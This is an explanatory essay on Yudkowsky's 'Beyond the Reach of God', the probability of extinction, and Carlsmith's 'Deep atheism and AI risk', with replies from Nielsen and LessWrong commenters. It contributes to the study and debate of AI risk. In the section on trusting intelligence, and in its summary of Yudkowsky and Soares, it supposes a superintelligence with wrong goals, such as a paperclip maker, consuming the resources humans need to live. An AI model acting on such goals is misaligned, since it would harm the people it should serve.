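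Another commenter showed the problem with treating mere possibility as enough reason to worry. He asked who is to say that, in a universe beyond the reach of God, the first civilisation able to revive frozen people won't be a theocracy that tortures them for a thousand years for trying to escape death. Nothing forbids this either, so it counts against the cryonics that Yudkowsky recommends. Someone correctly replied that it was "still a probability game", and the same is true of extinction. The stakes matter too. If the torture would be ten times as bad as a happy revival would be good, the happy revival has to be more than ten times as likely for the gamble to be worthwhile.

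High stakes can make even a small probability important. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of 160 million. To meet Hanson's demand, someone arguing for precautions needs some reason to think the probability is 2% rather than one in a billion, but doesn't have to prove that extinction is likely.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated such reasons at length on the same blog later in 2008, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) published the debate as a book. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that planned to dominate the economy by building tools that improve each other, and asked what would convince readers that it had even a tiny chance. He was asking whether a single project could take over rapidly, as Yudkowsky thought an AI might.

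Yudkowsky now makes the positive case most fully in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book with Nate Soares. They argue that developers can't precisely choose the goals that modern AI systems end up with, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would use the resources humans need to live, and that humanity would not get a second try. These claims don't follow from the neutrality of physics, although neutrality rules out one way of dismissing them. Writers on AI still refer readers to "Beyond the Reach of God". Mowshowitz (2026), for example, links to it in *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum*, a post about AI policy.

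### Does any lasting risk make extinction certain?

One commenter, Zubon, thought optimism could be refuted without estimating any particular danger. He wrote that if there is any chance of your annihilation, however small, you will not survive forever, because everything possible eventually happens. Backups would not help, since there would always be some chance that they all fail at once. The same argument would apply to humanity.

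Zubon is right if the risk stays the same. Suppose humanity has a 1% risk of extinction in every century. Its chance of surviving two centuries is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and its chance of surviving 100 centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. As the number of centuries grows, the chance of survival approaches zero.

But another reader replied that the risk might fall over time, and the total chance of destruction could then stay below 100%. If the risk is 1% in the first century and halves each century after that, the risks (1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on) never add up to more than 2%, so the chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

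| Centuries | Chance of survival if the risk stays at 1% | Chance of survival if the risk halves each century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98% |
| No limit | 0% | 98% |

The risk also has to fall fast enough. If it is 1/2 in the first period, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving the first three is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. The chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero, even though the risk in each period does too. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving forever is 1/2. When the risks are independent and each is below 100%, permanent survival is possible only if they add up to a finite total.

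The reader who made this reply admitted that the known laws of physics, including the speed of light and thermodynamics, seem to rule out permanent safety. A later commenter raised the possibility of a disaster that no backup could survive, such as a collapse of the vacuum of space. Any fixed risk of this kind, however small, would eventually prove Zubon right, though that might take a very long time. At one chance in a million per century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 69 million years.

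This gives a more definite meaning to Yudkowsky's hope that humans could build guardrails in a neutral universe. They would need to keep lowering risk, but not to eliminate it, which neutral laws may not permit. Banerjee and Bloom similarly conclude, in a newspaper essay about their research, that life turns out fairly only when individuals and society work hard to make it so.

Whether later generations will be safer also affects how much we gain by reducing the risk now. Harris's *Summary* explains the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that severe risks can weaken the case for making extinction prevention our overriding priority. With the constant 1% risk, humanity has an expected future of 99 centuries. Removing the whole risk from the present century only would raise this to 100, a gain of one century. If the risk were 20% per century, removing it from the present one would raise the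 expected future from four centuries to five, also a gain of one. But suppose the risk is 1% now and will fall to one in a million per century if we survive. The expected future is then close to a million centuries, and removing the present 1% adds about 10,000 centuries.

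## What does Carlsmith's "Deep atheism and AI risk" make of this outlook?

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks how much of the world a person can still trust after accepting that nothing forbids a catastrophe. The essay appeared in January 2024 as the second in a series called "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. Carlsmith thinks that much of the worry about AI, especially among Yudkowsky and his readers, comes from a fundamental mistrust of nature. He tries to work out what this mistrust is and how far the evidence supports it.

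### How the two essays are connected

Carlsmith doesn't mention *Beyond the Reach of God* by name. He quotes other writing by Yudkowsky, including the warning "You are not safe. Ever", lines about a hero with "only nothingness above", and Yudkowsky's essay in memory of his brother Yehuda, who died at nineteen. Carlsmith is therefore discussing Yudkowsky's outlook as a whole rather than the Game of Life parable.

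The explicit link between the two essays comes from a reader, one of LessWrong's curators, who recommended Carlsmith's in March 2024. The curator had already believed that there was no God and that bad things happened, but reading *Beyond the Reach of God* had still prompted a double take, something like "no, really tho". The curator had never been able to explain that reaction and thought Carlsmith had put it into words, though at greater length than necessary. This is one person's account, but it suggests that Carlsmith described an effect the parable has on some readers, whether or not he had the parable in mind.

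Some of those readers, who often call themselves rationalists, gather at the winter solstice. In December 2011 a LessWrong user posted a shortened version of *Beyond the Reach of God* for reading aloud, and a retrospective on the 2018 solstice in Boston links to the essay. Carlsmith went to his first rationalist solstice just after Donald Trump's election, when a lot felt bleak to him. He remembers the speakers saying plainly that things might not be OK and that nobody knew. He was grateful that no one offered him comfort without evidence.

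### Shallow and deep atheism

Carlsmith draws on *Grizzly Man*, Werner Herzog's film about Timothy Treadwell, who loved wild bears and lived among them until one killed and ate him. Herzog accuses Treadwell of not taking the "overwhelming indifference of Nature" seriously. Carlsmith hears the same accusation in Yudkowsky's writing about AI.

Carlsmith calls disbelief in an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good God "shallow atheism", and says it is the easy part. Deep atheism adds a fundamental mistrust of nature and of intelligence as such. Deep atheists also try to find and give up anything else they rely on as a child relies on a parent. Yudkowsky's list includes scientific tradition, admired teachers such as Richard Feynman, the rationalist community, and his own mother and father. He has written that losing his parents' religion broke his trust in the sanity of the people around him,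 and that nobody starts growing as a rationalist until that trust breaks. A shallow atheist might give up God but still trust democracy or technology in much the same way, as Yudkowsky complained in 2008.

Carlsmith draws his evidence of nature's indifference mainly from animals. He mentions wasps whose larvae eat living caterpillars from the inside, and old elephants that starve when their last set of teeth falls out. Human free will can't explain why deer burned in forest fires millions of years ago. The Christian writers C. S. Lewis and David Bentley Hart suggest that fallen angels may have corrupted the natural world, an answer Carlsmith plainly finds desperate.

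Some biologists had hoped that predators would evolve to have fewer young, so as not to exhaust their prey. Yudkowsky's counterexample was an experiment by Michael Wade. He wrote that when Wade bred beetles for low population, the adults instead adapted to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Carlsmith checked the paper and found that the low-population beetles were on average less cannibalistic than the unselected ones. But a LessWrong commenter quoted a passage in which Wade explains that the low populations differed widely. Some were more cannibalistic than the unselected beetles, while others grew more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Yudkowsky was therefore right that selection can produce a horrible solution, but in this experiment it also produced milder ones. Neither Carlsmith nor the commenter could find anything about female larvae.

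### Being open to bad news

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky should separate his rule for forming beliefs from his judgements about how far to trust particular things, such as a government or the course of evolution. The rule is to follow the evidence and never dismiss a possibility because it would be too horrible. People who follow this rule equally well can reach different judgements about what to trust, but Yudkowsky often accuses those who disagree with his judgements of breaking the rule.

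The rule comes from what rationalists call scout mindset, the motive to see things as they are and not as one wishes they were. Carlsmith points out that it leaves everyone exposed, including believers, since a theist who is 99% sure of a good God must still give some probability to an evil one. Lewis came to fear an evil God after his wife died of cancer. He wrote that he was less afraid of materialism than of the possibility that people are rats in a laboratory.

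Rationalists have a saying that people can stand the truth because they are already enduring it. Carlsmith replies that enduring a fact is different from enduring the knowledge of it. Someone with an undiagnosed fatal illness is already living with it, but learning of it could make her remaining months much worse. Carlsmith accepts that knowledge has broken some people, though perhaps fewer than we might expect. Yudkowsky had made a similar concession when he advised readers who value happiness above everything not to dwell on how unprotected they are.

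### Why expect indifference?

Carlsmith suggests that Yudkowsky's pessimism comes from combining shallow atheism and scout mindset with an assumption about priors, since being open to bad news isn't in itself a reason to expect it. If a perfect God made everything, we could assume that whatever exists is fundamentally good, even when we can't see how. Without God, a thing might still be good, but we need a particular reason to think so.

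Carlsmith compares this to a murder with a million possible suspects. Before looking at any evidence, we should give each suspect a probability of one in a million. A detective who begins by considering one particular suspect has skipped the step of finding evidence that points to that person. Similarly, if we shake a box of sand, we shouldn't expect to find a sandcastle in it, or anything especially bad. Most arrangements of sand are neither good nor bad, and Carlsmith's deep atheist expects the same of most arrangements of anything.

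A small calculation shows how strong this prior can be. Suppose we colour each cell of a ten-by-ten grid black or white by tossing a coin. There are 2<sup>100</sup> possible patterns, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Even if a trillion of them were beautiful, our chance of producing one would be roughly one in a billion billion.

But Carlsmith admits that the result depends on what we count as good. Suppose a pattern is good as long as it contains no suffering, and only a trillion patterns contain any. The same coin tosses would then almost certainly give a good result. Carlsmith concludes that people whose ethics is mainly about preventing suffering should be the optimists, at least before they look at the actual world. Yudkowsky's values are far more demanding, since he wants friendship, discovery and much else, and thinks a future missing a few of these could be almost worthless.

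Evidence can also overwhelm a prior very quickly. A fingerprint that would match an innocent person only once in 100 million times would make Snodgras almost certainly guilty. Carlsmith's own examples are his name and his car, since most people aren't called Joe and most arrangements of atoms aren't cars. He therefore wants evidence, not priors, to settle how much we trust.

Carlsmith suspects that Yudkowsky also assumes that people usually become optimistic through wishful thinking. This psychological claim needs evidence too. The experiments on purpose and big causes show that such biases exist, but they can't show that any particular optimist is biased.

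The image of the sandbox has a further weakness, since natural selection doesn't arrange matter at random. Carlsmith addresses this when he asks where anything good comes from in such a world. He answers that it comes from human hearts, meaning what people care about. Evolution wasn't directed at anything good, but it produced creatures who care about pleasure, love and friendship, in surroundings where those things could be found, so we shouldn't be surprised that much of what we value is nearby.

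### Can we trust intelligence?

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be able to reshape the world, but he trusts intelligence only to reach goals, not to choose good ones. Carlsmith agrees and cites David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. An agent can use its intelligence to learn new facts and find contradictions in its thinking. On this view, though, when someone reasons her way to rejecting one of her values, she does so because of another value she already had.

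This is how deep atheism leads to worry about AI. Suppose engineers accidentally build a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips. More intelligence will make it better at making paperclips, but won't by itself make it care about the people whose atoms it could use.

Some philosophers, called non-naturalist moral realists, believe there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone cares about and are not part of the natural world. Carlsmith asks how humans could know such truths. If the truths have no influence on nature, they played no part in how evolution shaped our moral feelings. Those feelings could then be correct only by luck, and we would have no better claim to moral knowledge than the paperclip maker.

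If people can perceive moral truths through reason, however, a sufficiently intelligent machine should perceive them too. Developers would hardly need to train an AI to behave well, because it would eventually work out that friendship matters more than paperclips. The young Yudkowsky relied on nearly the same argument when he planned to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. Carlsmith observes that few moral realists would rely on it in practice. They tend to add that an AI might know what is right and not care, as people sometimes accept that they should give money to charity and then keep it. This view is more believable, but it no longer gives us a reason to expect the AI to behave well.

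A LessWrong reviewer who returned to the essay two years later thought Carlsmith had chosen a weak version of moral realism. The reviewer preferred to compare moral truths with mathematical ones. Advanced aliens would probably use something like the natural numbers, and perhaps advanced minds would also converge on some moral principles. The comparison answers the complaint that moral truths would have to be inaccessible. But two people can agree about arithmetic and still want different things, and the reviewer, too, doubted that convergence would solve the problem of AI risk.

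If intelligence won't supply good values, they must come from elsewhere, and Yudkowsky looks to humanity. He has written that a future not shaped by detailed human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". But human values differ too, as Carlsmith points out in a later essay of the series, *An even deeper atheism*, and a Stalin with a superintelligence might be no better for the world than the paperclip maker. People worried about AI are often impatient with the question of whose values a machine should have, understandably, since they think everyone is about to be killed, but the question remains. Someone who distrusts every mind whose values differ from her own may end up trusting only herself.

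### Is constant vigilance worth it?

Yudkowsky's heroes check everything for themselves. His version of Harry Potter says that he never felt he could trust his parents' decisions, and that a hero is someone with nobody else to take final responsibility. Carlsmith finds this way of living "grinding and relentless and tiring". He borrows an objection from Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, that vigilance takes time and energy, and that the mere possibility of danger isn't enough to justify it.

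Suppose a person with forty years left to live, or about 21 million minutes, could do a daily check that takes ten minutes and prevents a one-in-ten-million chance of dying that day. Each check would save her about two minutes of life on average, less than the time it takes. If the chance were one in a million, the check would save about 21 minutes and be worth making. Fastening a seat belt takes only a few seconds, so it is worth doing against even very small risks. The same arithmetic applies to humanity, but with eight billion lives at stake, a much smaller probability can justify a great deal of checking.

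Carlsmith adds that people can earn trust. A careful reasoner might look at her parents and her government, find that they were sane and competent and that she was in little danger, and rightly relax, but Yudkowsky looked and found the opposite. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky is most convincing when he writes directly about death, as in the essay about his brother. Death, disease and poverty are real, and everyone will face some of them. Carlsmith finds him less convincing on the incompetence of institutions such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

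Even an unreliable parent may be more reliable than the child. An engineer who says a bridge is safe could be wrong, but that gives me no reason to inspect it myself unless I could do better. Carlsmith notes that one way to have no parents is to decide that everyone else is a child by comparison. Yudkowsky's habit of seeing others this way may reflect an accurate view of his own ability, but it doesn't follow from rationality, and most people would be mistaken to copy it.

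### Does mistrust treat nature as a person?

One commenter objected that trust and distrust are social emotions, so feeling either towards nature means treating it as somebody. The commenter argued that this makes deep atheism in a way closer to religion than shallow atheism is, and that a really deep atheist would stop imagining nature as a person at all.

Carlsmith invites readers to see nature as hostile when he describes it as a terrible mother with dead eyes who eats her babies. But his argument doesn't depend on that language, since he concludes that most of reality is blank, not malicious. We can also distrust a rotten plank without thinking it wishes us harm. Yudkowsky, though furious with the universe, writes in his essay about his brother that he doesn't believe it is evil. The commenter's warning is still useful, because a person who feels that nature is out to get her will probably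 overestimate the danger.

More broadly, the LessWrong reviewer suspected that arguments for or against deep atheism mostly come after people have formed their sense of what reality is like, which rests on a huge number of experiences they can't fully put into words. The reviewer also advised ordinary people not to try to believe in deep atheism, since this was unlikely to do them any good. That seems fair as a comment on the general mood, but deep atheists also make more specific claims that we can argue about and partly test, such as the claim that a highly intelligent machine need not share human values.

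### Nielsen's optimistic cosmism

The physicist Michael Nielsen is an atheist but not quite a deep one. In *Notes on deep atheism* (2025), he calls himself an optimistic cosmist. He agrees that the laws of physics show no obvious friendliness towards us, but is struck by how much they allow small physical systems such as human beings to achieve. We can easily imagine universes that nobody inside them could understand or control. In ours, people can discover simple theories that work and use them to make their surroundings safer. Our universe also allows immune systems and courts of law. Several billion people will live past seventy, learn to read and eat enough for most of their lives.

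This is a good corrective to Carlsmith's wasps and elephants, though it doesn't contradict neutrality. Yudkowsky had also hoped that people could build guardrails and padding out of neutral matter. Nielsen adds that this possibility is itself a surprising fact about the universe, which a prior based on shaken sand would not lead us to expect. He acknowledges that only a universe friendly enough to produce thinkers could contain anyone to be surprised. Similarly, our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a civilisation that had destroyed itself would have nobody left to consider the evidence.

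Nielsen is less sure of his optimism than he used to be. He discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", roughly the idea that many civilisations will eventually discover a technology that destroys them. If this is true, the features of the universe that let us build safe places also ensure that we will one day ruin them. Nuclear weapons may already be such a technology, and Nielsen worries most about artificial superintelligence.

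Nielsen doesn't expect the name "deep atheism" to catch on, because someone could believe in God and still think Him cruel, as Lewis briefly feared. Albert Einstein didn't believe in a personal God but had great faith in the order of the universe. Nielsen does like how the name connects the idea to religion. He doubts that "friendly" and "hostile" have a clear meaning outside the concerns of mammals like us, so he thinks turning deep atheism into a scientific question would take a great deal of work.

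### What a believer can reply

A theist commenting on Carlsmith's essay found it condescending and said that suffering is irrelevant to whether God exists. Another reader replied that suffering is relevant to whether God is good, and that a powerful God who didn't care about us would be one more hungry bear. The reply is right, because only a good God would give anyone reason to trust the world.

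Carlsmith is more sympathetic to religion than the theist supposed. He tries to imagine learning that reality is wholly good and wonders which of his fears would disappear. He notes that belief in God needn't make people passive, citing the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who thought humans are creatures but also creators with a duty to resist evil. He also counts his own deepest moral experiences as some evidence for believers, because they feel like perceptions of something that was already there, and he thinks theism and moral realism fit that feeling better than his own view does. But he rejects the argument that life would be meaningless without God, because a conclusion can be unpleasant and still be true.

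### Love without trust

Carlsmith had already noticed a reverence in many rationalists. They want to face reality for its own sake, however bad it is, and he regards this as a kind of spirituality. They would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them pleasant illusions, even if they knew that their charitable goals would be met without their help.

Carlsmith ended the series in June 2024 with an essay about loving a world that one doesn't trust. He had spent much of the series warning that mistrust can turn into a desire to control everything. Here he wanted to give proper credit to the active, resisting side of deep atheism, and he returned to Yudkowsky's anger at his brother's death. He insists that bad things are bad and that reverence shouldn't make us call them anything else. But he thinks a person can love the world without believing it is safe or fundamentally good.
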